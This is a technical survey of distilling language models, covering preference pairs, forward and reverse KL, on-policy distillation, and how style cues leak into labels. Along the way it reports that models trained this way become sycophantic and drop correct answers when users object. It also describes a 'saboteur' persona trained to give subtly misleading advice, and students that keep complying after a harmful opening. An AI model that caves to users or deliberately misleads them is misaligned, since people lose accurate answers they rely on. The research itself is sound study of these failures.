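Olmo 3's pairs that prefer Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's are based on delta learning. This idea also helped to explain why the first judged pairs had failed. The newer models in the pool were probably all so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed, and the developers fixed this by widening the gap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the final mixture for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model as 125,000 Qwen pairs, 125,000 judged pairs from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. According to *Olmo 3*, the Qwen pairs and the judged pairs improved different skills.

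But a large model and a small one differ in more than quality. Blank and colleagues tested how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and found that the rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during Olmo 3's DPO stage. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised it to 35 percent, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6 percent. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, yet Blank and colleagues found no examples of giving in in the training data. As with the bold headings, the student moved in the direction of the difference between the two models, but this time nobody had chosen that difference.

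*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how much an irrelevant feature can reveal about the label when one model always writes the preferred answer and another always writes the rejected one. If the feature appears in a share p of the first model's answers and a share q of the second's, guessing the label from the feature alone succeeds with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the preferred answers come from a larger model that uses bullet points in 70 percent of its answers, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that uses them in 30 percent, an answer with bullet points is the preferred one 70 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When the answers come from a varied pool of models, as in UltraFeedback, much of the bias cancels out.

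The advantage of mixed data also held for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, whose average rose by 4.8 points with judged answers from many models and fell by 0.1 with answers from a single pair. Adding more models without a judge closed part of the gap for most students. Geng and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two kinds of data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The projects used different students and mostly different answer-writing models, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results. A developer could reasonably start with a single pair of models because it is cheap, but should compare the result with that from a more varied set.

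### Rejected answers from smaller models

Using the student's own answers as the rejected ones seems sensible because it targets the student's actual mistakes. *SODA* does this after a round of distilled SFT, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student's own answers are the best choice, using Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

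Each student first went through SFT on GPT-4o's correct answers to 75,752 coding problems. DPO then used another 24,248 problems, with GPT-4o's answers always preferred. Only the source of the rejected answers varied: the student before SFT, the student after SFT, or a smaller instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with no further training. Every preferred answer passed its problem's tests, and every rejected answer failed at least one. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on 5,000 new problems.

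| Student | After distilled SFT | More SFT on the preferred answers | DPO, student's own rejected answers | DPO, smaller models' rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7–54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2–59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1–63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1–65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations of a student and a smaller model beat both versions of the student's own answers. For the two smallest students, DPO against their own answers did worse than stopping after SFT. Generating answers with the smaller models took an estimated 0.9 to 50.1 percent of the computation needed to generate them with the student.

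The researchers also gradually replaced the 14-billion-parameter student's own rejected answers with ones from Llama 3.2 1B. The success rate rose at every step, from 59.73 percent when all the rejected answers came from the student to 63.28 percent when they all came from the smaller model. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the two models belonging to the same family.

Most of the gain seems to be in consistency. When one success in four attempts counted as a pass, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 76.0 percent with its own rejected answers and 76.1 percent with the best smaller model's. On a standard set of maths problems, rejected answers from the best smaller model again worked better than the student's own at every student size, but those from some other smaller models didn't.

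### Why a worse mistake can teach more

Cai and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a program that should return the largest number in a list. A weak model might return the smallest number instead, and rejecting that program teaches the student to look for the maximum. A stronger model might find the maximum correctly but never return a number below zero. Its code for finding the maximum matches the correct program's, so that part cancels out and the pair teaches the student only to handle negative numbers. After SFT, a student's own failures are often near misses of this kind, and the student already gives them a high probability. The researchers propose that a good rejected answer should look like an attempt at the task but have a low probability under the reference model.

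To test the claim about probability, they took eight answers to each problem from the same model and used either a less probable or a more probable one as the rejected answer. They kept only problems where the choices passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Rejecting the less probable answers produced better students, by 0.45 to 1.26 points, for all five models used to write the answers.

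They tested how much resemblance matters by damaging the rejected answers in stages. For each student, the last row below uses the intact answers of one smaller model.

| Rejected text | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (more SFT) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish of the same length | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Code from another problem, tokens shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
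| Code from another problem, intact | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Wrong answer to the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Gibberish added almost nothing for any student but the smallest. Shuffled code helped all four, even though it came from a different problem and was no longer a working program. Part of the benefit must therefore come from steering the student away from general features of the smaller model's code, such as its choice of tokens, rather than from correcting particular mistakes. Most differences between adjacent rows are under a point, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison.

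All of these tasks had answers that a program could check. Cai and colleagues didn't test refusals, honesty or any other value, and the result may not carry over to them. Suppose GPT-4o refuses a harmful request in polished prose and a small model complies clumsily. The student could lower the DPO loss by learning to write polished prose, without learning when to refuse.

### When the source of an answer gives away the label

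Safety training appears vulnerable to this kind of shortcut. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on helpful and safe answers, then ran DPO with several kinds of pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They tested each student on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the maximum harm score. The table shows averages over the six students.

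| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's | Student's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the last three rows. Similar sets of pairs made almost no difference on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the safety problem.

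When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues concluded that the student had learned superficial signs of who wrote an answer, though they couldn't identify those signs. In a related dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the student's own, the ASR was 51 percent. It was 49 percent after they matched the answers' lengths, 60 percent after they cleaned up the formatting and 53 percent after they matched relevance to the prompt. Pairs that were very hard to separate also gave poor results, perhaps because they contained too little information about safety.

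Some of the difference may come from the labels. If the student already refused a request, pairing its refusal with GPT-4o's would train it against a safe answer, whereas a reward model could rank the two on their merits. The advantage of the student's own answers over the large pool also disappears on a cruder test that looks for refusal phrases. On that test, the pool of 11 models had an average ASR of 36 percent, compared with 54 percent for the student's own answers. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the student's did worse than either method on both measures.

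Although Wang and colleagues blame the use of several models, their results don't rule out a varied pool. Their worst datasets each took every preferred answer from one source and every rejected answer from another, the arrangement that *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* criticises. Larger pools did much better, and using one model for both answers entirely removed the stylistic clue to which was preferred. Both papers therefore support checking, before training, whether a simple classifier can identify the preferred answer from its style.

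The conflict with Cai and colleagues is harder to resolve. Their students' own answers after SFT were the closest in style to GPT-4o's, so they should have offered the fewest shortcuts, yet they worked worst as rejected answers for coding. Perhaps shortcuts matter less when a program has confirmed that one answer is right and the other wrong. Neither paper tests rejected answers from a much smaller model in safety training, which would be the most direct comparison.

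### Written principles on the preferred side

Teacher-student pairs can also give a model a particular character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person principles for each of 11 personas, including a humorous assistant, a loving one and one devoted to humanity's flourishing. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers with these principles in its instructions. The students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, wrote the rejected answers without the principles. The researchers then used DPO to train each student to show the character by default.

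In a second stage, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the results. To test how robust the character was, they started a conversation with an ordinary answer from the original model, then asked the trained student to say more. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the reply, with 1 being a perfect score. The scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after DPO alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. When a user told the models to stop role-playing, the fully trained students also stayed in character better, on average, than models that only had the persona in their instructions.

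Training made the students more alike. The researchers had each model choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and answer without revealing its choice. A judge then inferred the choice from the answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The students also became less likely to choose opposing traits, although the principles described only the desired traits. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model as the teacher, so it may have been especially good at recognising traits as GLM expresses them.

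Because the preferred answers came from a larger model, each pair also contained differences unrelated to the principles. Those differences can't explain the whole result, since the same teacher produced 11 personas that a classifier could tell apart. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability for the benign personas they tested, with at least one clear exception. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona, which was meant to make the model tell hard truths.

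The method worked for harmful principles too. One of the 11 personas was a saboteur who gives plausible but misleading advice, and training Llama on it lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 67.4 to 53.9. The researchers suspect the score fell because the model was following the persona's principles, which called for subtly wrong answers.

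## Training on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities

Written answers and rankings show only the teacher's choices. A developer with white-box access can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every token it might have written.

The developer has to choose how to measure the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and whether to measure it on text written by the teacher or by the student. Many projects change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which choice produced an improvement.

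### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and it can be computed in two directions. Let T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v after some text, and S(v) the student's probability for v after the same text.

forward KL = Σᵥ T(v) log( T(v) / S(v) )
reverse KL = Σᵥ S(v) log( S(v) / T(v) )

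Forward KL averages over tokens sampled from the teacher, and reverse KL averages over tokens sampled from the student. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher, which is normal for a small model.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and there are only three ways to respond. The table compares two imperfect students with the teacher.

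| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Compliance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Student B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Student B is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, although it complies about a quarter of the time. This barely affects its total because forward KL gives compliance a weight of only 0.01. Student A almost never refuses curtly, which adds 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01) = 1.43 to its total. Student A is closer by reverse KL, which gives B's compliance a weight of 0.26. That compliance adds 0.85 to B's total, while A's missing curt refusals add nothing to A's.

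Researchers call forward KL mode-covering, since the student has to cover every response the teacher might give, and reverse KL mode-seeking, since the student can settle on one response the teacher often gives. Reverse KL gives the safer result here only because the teacher's most likely response is a refusal. If the teacher usually complied, the student could settle on compliance instead.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a controlled study from the University of Cambridge, derives how each measure changes the student during training. The slope with respect to the student's raw score for token v is

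forward: S(v) − T(v)
reverse: S(v) × [ log( S(v) / T(v) ) − reverse KL ]

Training raises the score when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. For student A's curt refusal, the slope is −0.38 under forward KL and −0.04 under reverse KL, so forward KL pushes the score up about nine times as hard. For student B's compliance, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.68, so reverse KL pushes the score down nearly three times as hard. The forward slope always lies between −1 and 1, but the reverse slope has no upper limit because the teacher's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Very large slopes can make training unstable.

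Distilled SFT is, on average, equivalent to reducing forward KL on the teacher's text.

### How on-policy distillation works

Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own answers gives the student more information than the answers alone, but it doesn't cure exposure bias. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an influential account by an American AI company, describes a simple version:

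1. The student answers a batch of prompts. The company's usual batch has 64 prompts with four answers each.
2. The teacher reads each answer, without writing anything, and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.
3. Each token receives a reward, which is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable. The changed student then answers new prompts.

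For a token yₜ in an answer to prompt x, the reward is

rₜ = log T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is 1.1. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the reward equals minus the reverse KL, so the procedure reduces this loss:

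L = E[ Σₜ KL( S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y written by the student

Each update treats the text so far as fixed and is based only on the next token, not on how that token will affect the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines tried basing each token's training signal partly on later tokens as well and saw no improvement.

The method comes mainly from two 2023 papers. As Tang and Yang (2026) recount in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) set out the approach for several measures of the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities. MiniLLM used reverse KL to discourage the student from giving high probability to text to which the teacher gives low probability.

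### Why a score for every token helps

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it usually gives each answer a single reward. If a student gets a calculation wrong, the reward shows that the answer was bad, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. On-policy distillation scores every token, so a 1,000-token answer gives the student 1,000 scores instead of one.

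One of the company's examples is a puzzle about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The 4-billion-parameter student treated it as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each misguided line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written. This helps locate the original mistake, but it also means that a wrong answer can get a good score.

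To measure the benefit of the denser signal, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Distillation took under ten updates to reach the level that reinforcement learning had reached in 70, and the researchers estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less computation in total. Much of the computation in the original training had gone into finding a good strategy by trial and error, so the reduction is possible only when there is already a teacher that has found one.

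The denser signal also lets the student learn more from each prompt. The researchers trained a student on 5,120 of its own answers to a single maths problem, and it roughly matched its teacher on a separate set of competition problems. By contrast, reinforcement learning on one repeated problem often teaches a model only to memorise the final answer.

### Qwen3's small models

The method's best-known use is in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of post-training, two of which used reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, the developers replaced all four stages with what they call strong-to-weak distillation.

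The training has two phases. In the first, the students learn from answers the teachers wrote, some with long reasoning and some without. This gives them basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch between the two modes. In the second, the students write their own answers in either mode, and training brings their word-by-word probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also take images.

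The developers compared the second phase with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter student and using only maths and coding prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 (maths) | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
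| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, with about a tenth of the computation. When one success in 64 attempts counted as a pass, distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 90.0 to 93.3, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0. This suggests the student learned to solve some problems it had almost never solved before. The figure of 1,800 hours evidently doesn't include training the teacher, which needed its own reinforcement learning. A company that has to train a large model anyway can disregard that extra computation, and it can use the same teacher for a whole family of students.

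Results for intent alignment are also good, though they reflect both phases together. With reasoning turned on, the finished 8-billion-parameter student matched the 32-billion-parameter model's score of 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instructions that can be checked. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model rewards less definable qualities, the student scored 85.8 and the larger model 93.8.

### Restoring instruction following

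On-policy distillation can also repair alignment that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the documents but got much worse at following instructions. Mixing in ordinary chat data, with answers from the original Qwen3-8B, reduced the damage, but no mixture prevented it.

They then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts from Tulu 3, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

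| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation recovered four of the six lost points on IFEval. The model's knowledge of the documents also improved, although this stage used none of them, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions. The teacher and student were the same size, so the distillation did not compress the model. Instead, it used the earlier model's behavior as a target for the later one, which avoided rebuilding the reward models and data behind the original training.

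Plain fine-tuning on the original model's text seems a poor substitute for on-policy distillation. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers it had written itself, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update), even though such training should in theory change nothing. They attribute the drop to small differences between each batch of answers and the model's average behaviour. Training on a batch shifts the model a little, so the old answers no longer quite match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, a fixed teacher keeps pulling the student back.

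### Combining several teachers

By 2026 the method had moved into the training of the largest open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a family whose biggest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The company's previous pipeline had a further stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, the developers replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers into one student. The loss adds up the reverse KL to each teacher Tᵢ, with a weight wᵢ for its importance:

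L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL( S ‖ Tᵢ )

In practice, the student learns mainly from the specialist that suits the task, such as the maths teacher for a maths problem. The aim is to combine the specialists' abilities in one model rather than to shrink a model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialists in this way, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

Most earlier projects scored only the token the student chose. The DeepSeek developers found this too noisy and often unstable, so they compared the student's and teachers' probabilities across the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much space. They instead stored each teacher's final internal state at each position, about 7,000 numbers for the largest model, and recalculated the probabilities when needed.

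Smaller experiments suggest that much of this detail isn't needed. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced each token's reward with +1 if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and −1 if lower. A 4-billion-parameter student's average maths score rose from 42.0 to 65.1 with this method, compared with 64.1 with ordinary reverse KL. It still reached 64.5 when only the tokens that the teacher strongly preferred counted, less than 1.5 percent of the total. The researchers' explanation is that the student keeps returning to similar situations, so if an update goes too far, the sign of the reward flips and the next update corrects it. These tests compared probabilities only for the chosen tokens and used single teachers, so they don't show that DeepSeek's extra precision was unnecessary.

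The same researchers point out that when each prompt is assigned to one specialist, an update that helps with maths can damage coding. In their alternative, all the teachers score every token. When the scores conflict, the student follows the relevant specialist unless the other teachers' scores weigh strongly against it. This did better in both maths and coding than separate assignment. The researchers did not test conflicts between a specialist and a teacher that refuses harmful requests, the important case for alignment.

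*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* argues that the gains from on-policy distillation come largely from suppressing unlikely tokens that the student happens to sample. A version of the training with no teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by 35 points, almost 17 more than on-policy distillation did. Some of the improvement in maths that people credit to teachers may therefore come from the student becoming more consistent. This explanation works less well for preferences, because a model may be able to improve its maths without a teacher, but it can't learn from its unlikely tokens which requests a developer wants it to refuse.

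### Does the student have to write the text?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of on-policy training. Qwen3 compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which is also on-policy, so the result shows the value of a denser signal rather than of student-written text. Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with more fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but the two methods differed in the text, the direction of KL and the form of the signal.

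The Cambridge study, published in September 2026, varied these choices separately. Its main experiments trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The researchers first trained each teacher further on its task so that it had something to teach. They then tested student-written and teacher-written text with both directions of KL at two learning rates, running each combination three times. Every run compared probabilities over the full vocabulary, so teacher-written text gave the student much more information than it does in distilled SFT.

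The best average accuracy was 72 percent with student-written text and 73 percent with teacher-written text. The direction of KL mattered more than who wrote the text. Forward KL scored between 71 and 73 percent in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 percent.

To see why, the researchers blended the two models' probabilities to produce text anywhere between the student's and the teacher's. On Countdown, the student stayed above 80 percent across the whole range with forward KL. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL worked well on text close to the student's own and poorly on text close to the teacher's. This fits the slopes given earlier, since the student learns little from reverse KL about tokens it rarely uses. Developers therefore have a good reason to use student-written text with reverse KL but may not need it with forward KL.

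On-policy training also did not protect the students' other abilities. The researchers measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval. At the lower learning rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of the source of the training text. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and IFEval was among the benchmarks with the largest drops. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of this loss without reducing accuracy on the target task. A developer who sees a student forget how to follow instructions should probably try a lower learning rate before switching to on-policy training.

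This conflicts with Thinking Machines' finding that every practical learning rate did damage. The two projects used models of very different sizes, and the company's model had already gone through extensive post-training, which may have been easier to disturb. The Cambridge researchers also repeated their experiment with sampled tokens instead of full probabilities and again found that the learning rate mattered most, so the use of full probabilities alone doesn't explain the difference.

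Training on student-written text had some advantages. On a harder version of Countdown, with four numbers instead of three, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 percent higher than those trained on teacher-written text, with either direction of KL. The lead didn't reliably last through a further round of reinforcement learning, after which some of the students trained on teacher-written text did best. On maths problems with longer answers, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, but the researchers ran each combination only once. Answers in the main tasks averaged around 100 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

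The clearest difference was in style. The researchers told a teacher to reason only in Spanish and used it to train an English-speaking student on science questions. With three of the four combinations, the student switched almost completely to Spanish. Only on-policy training with reverse KL left it answering in English. They think this happened because the student began its answers in English and the teacher, despite its instructions, still gave reasonable probabilities to English continuations. The student could match those without ever trying Spanish. Forward KL would have penalised it for giving Spanish a low probability, and training on teacher-written text would have made it continue answers already in Spanish.

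For alignment, the combination may help by sparing a student its teacher's stock phrases, but it could also hurt by leaving out a tone or a habit of caution that the developer wanted. A language is easy to notice, so the test doesn't show whether less visible dispositions pass from teacher to student.

These results contradict the claim that on-policy training is better in general. It also takes more compute, because the student must keep generating new text, while a set of teacher answers can be reused many times. The Cambridge researchers recommend routinely comparing it with off-policy distillation. However, their students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the results may differ for large models and very long answers.

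### Text the teacher wouldn't have written

On-policy distillation exposes the student to its own mistakes, but it also requires the teacher to judge unfamiliar text. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition maths problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave a lower probability to the next token it ranked most likely. That probability stayed much higher when the teacher was continuing its own text.

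The teacher gives a weak signal when it assigns similar probabilities to all the plausible next tokens. Its part of the reward is then about the same whichever token the student picks. The rest of the reward depends almost entirely on the student's own probabilities and provides little correction. The student may then drift further, which makes the teacher's probabilities even more similar. In line with this, students improved as the researchers raised the length limit for training answers from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, stopped improving at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

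Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next step. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score across six maths and coding benchmarks by 2.57 points, and its score on the maths test with the longest answers by 4.92 points. The reward slows the drift but doesn't return the student to the point where it went wrong.

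A teacher's confident predictions can also be unhelpful, because the most likely continuation of a mistaken solution is often more of the same mistake. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student mainly on problems it often got wrong. The student's KL divergence from the teacher kept falling, but so did its accuracy. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations in their main count. The same training code raised a weaker student's score on easier maths problems from 43.6 to 48.2 percent, so a simple programming error is an unlikely cause.

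The size of the harm is very uncertain. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The untrained student's score also varied from 40.0 to 46.7 percent across repeated tests. The direction of the result still matters because Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable", reasoning that a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is true, but the teacher's probabilities depend on everything the student has already written, including any mistakes. The same problem could arise with harmful answers, since Qi and colleagues found that aligned models often keep complying after a harmful opening.

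### Skills transfer better than facts

Even with a reliable signal, reverse KL can't easily teach a student something it would almost never write. Suppose the teacher gives the right date for an event a probability of 95 percent and a wrong date 5 percent, while the student gives the right date 0.1 percent and the wrong one 99.9 percent. Using the earlier formulas, forward KL pushes the right date up almost 100 times as hard as reverse KL does. With sampled tokens, the teacher also can't reward the right date until the student writes it, which it would do about once in 1,000 attempts.

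Tang and Yang (October 2026) tested this with made-up facts. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model could know an entry only by memorising it. One table might turn 1234 and 5678 into 9025 by looking up each pair of digits separately. The skill was combining several lookups, either in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, or in a branching tree, where the model works out separate branches and has to retrieve earlier results to join them.

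The students, built from four base models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, began by learning 20 tables and how to follow chains. One set of teachers then learned five more tables, and another learned to solve trees using the original 20. On-policy distillation with reverse KL gave these average results:

| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student accuracy | With a teacher that had learned nothing extra |
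|---|---|---|---|
| Branching trees | Trees of an unfamiliar shape | 79.10% | 0.72% |
| Five new tables | Single lookups in those tables | 13.12% | 0.03% |

The students learned to solve trees whose shapes appeared in neither their own training nor their teachers', so they hadn't just memorised particular patterns. Suppressing unlikely tokens probably doesn't explain this success, because the students could barely solve trees beforehand. The new facts mostly failed to transfer, and accuracy was only 0.54 percent on chains where every step needed a new table.

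When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much of the factual learning returned, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. Student-written text mainly helped the student carry out several steps correctly. They found a similar pattern outside the artificial setting, where on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised competition maths scores by 6.47 points but didn't improve recall of recent facts.

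These results give a reason for Qwen3's order of training. Learning from the teacher's written answers first makes the right tokens possible, and on-policy training can then make them more likely. The same order seems sensible for alignment. If a student already refuses some harmful requests, the teacher can reinforce those refusals, but a student that never refuses will probably need written examples first.

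## Passing preferences to students with little capacity

Preference training tends to do less for very small models than for larger ones. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models of three sizes with DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.34 points, a 1.8-billion-parameter model gained 0.07 and a 500-million-parameter model lost 0.02.

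The same thing happened within a single model family. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 students on answers from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, then used DPO to train them to prefer the teacher's answers to their own. DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's MT-Bench score from 5.36 to 5.97, but raised the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score only from 3.71 to 3.72.

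Smaller models don't always gain less, though. In another of Gao and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised Llama 2 7B's MT-Bench score by only 0.03 points, while Llama 3.2 1B gained 0.11 from the same preference data. With a different dataset, the larger model gained 0.25 and the smaller one 0.09. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

### Is capacity the problem?

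Gao and colleagues suggest that limited capacity is the cause. A small model has fewer parameters to store both its general skills and the subtleties of human preferences. It may therefore overfit the training pairs or get worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. They also blame the usual training signal, which is based on whole answers and may be too coarse for a small model to learn from easily.

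Their experiments don't measure capacity directly, and some evidence suggests it isn't the only limit. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, worked with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of a model with DPO and another as a preference model, which scores answers instead of writing them. The preference model judged newly generated answers more accurately than the DPO model's probabilities did. Both copies started from the same parameters, so a small network can evidently hold more information about preferences than it learns from DPO. But recognising a good answer is probably easier than writing one, so capacity may still limit what a small student can do with that information.

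### Comparing a teacher with its earlier self

Gao and colleagues address this by getting a more detailed signal from a larger teacher. It is hard to tell from an aligned teacher's probabilities alone which tokens preference training favoured, because a token can be probable just because it is common. Comparing the teacher with a copy from before its preference training shows what that training changed. Preference training favoured a token if the aligned version gives it a higher probability than the earlier copy does, and had no effect on it if the two probabilities are the same.

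The mathematics comes from DPO, where the reward for an answer is a log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The same kind of ratio applies to a single token:

A(a | s) = β log( π_dpo(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Here s is the prompt and the answer so far, a is a possible next token, and π_dpo and π_ref are the teacher after and before DPO. A is the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much better one choice is than the model's average choice at that point. The formula is exact only if DPO has trained the teacher perfectly, so in practice it gives an estimate.

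Suppose an answer about a skin problem begins "This mole is". Before DPO, the teacher gave "definitely" a probability of 50 percent, "possibly" 30 percent and "just" 20 percent, and after DPO it gives them 25, 60 and 15 percent. The log-ratios are −0.69, 0.69 and −0.29, so preference training has favoured caution. A student that gives the three words 60, 20 and 20 percent has an average log-ratio of −0.33. If it moves to 30, 50 and 20 percent, the average rises to 0.08.

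Gao and colleagues' method, Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), trains the student to raise this average:

1. The researchers fine-tune the teacher and the student on the same 10,000 instruction examples, then train a copy of the teacher with DPO.
2. The student answers every prompt in the preference dataset.
3. Both versions of the teacher read the student's answers. At each position, the software stores the log-ratios for the aligned teacher's 50 most probable tokens.
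4. The student trains on these log-ratios and, at the same time, on the dataset's preferred answers.

For a prompt x with preferred answer y and student answer ŷ, the loss is

L = L_SFT(x, y) − γ Σₜ Σₐ π(a | sₜ) log( π_dpo(a | sₜ) / π_ref(a | sₜ) )

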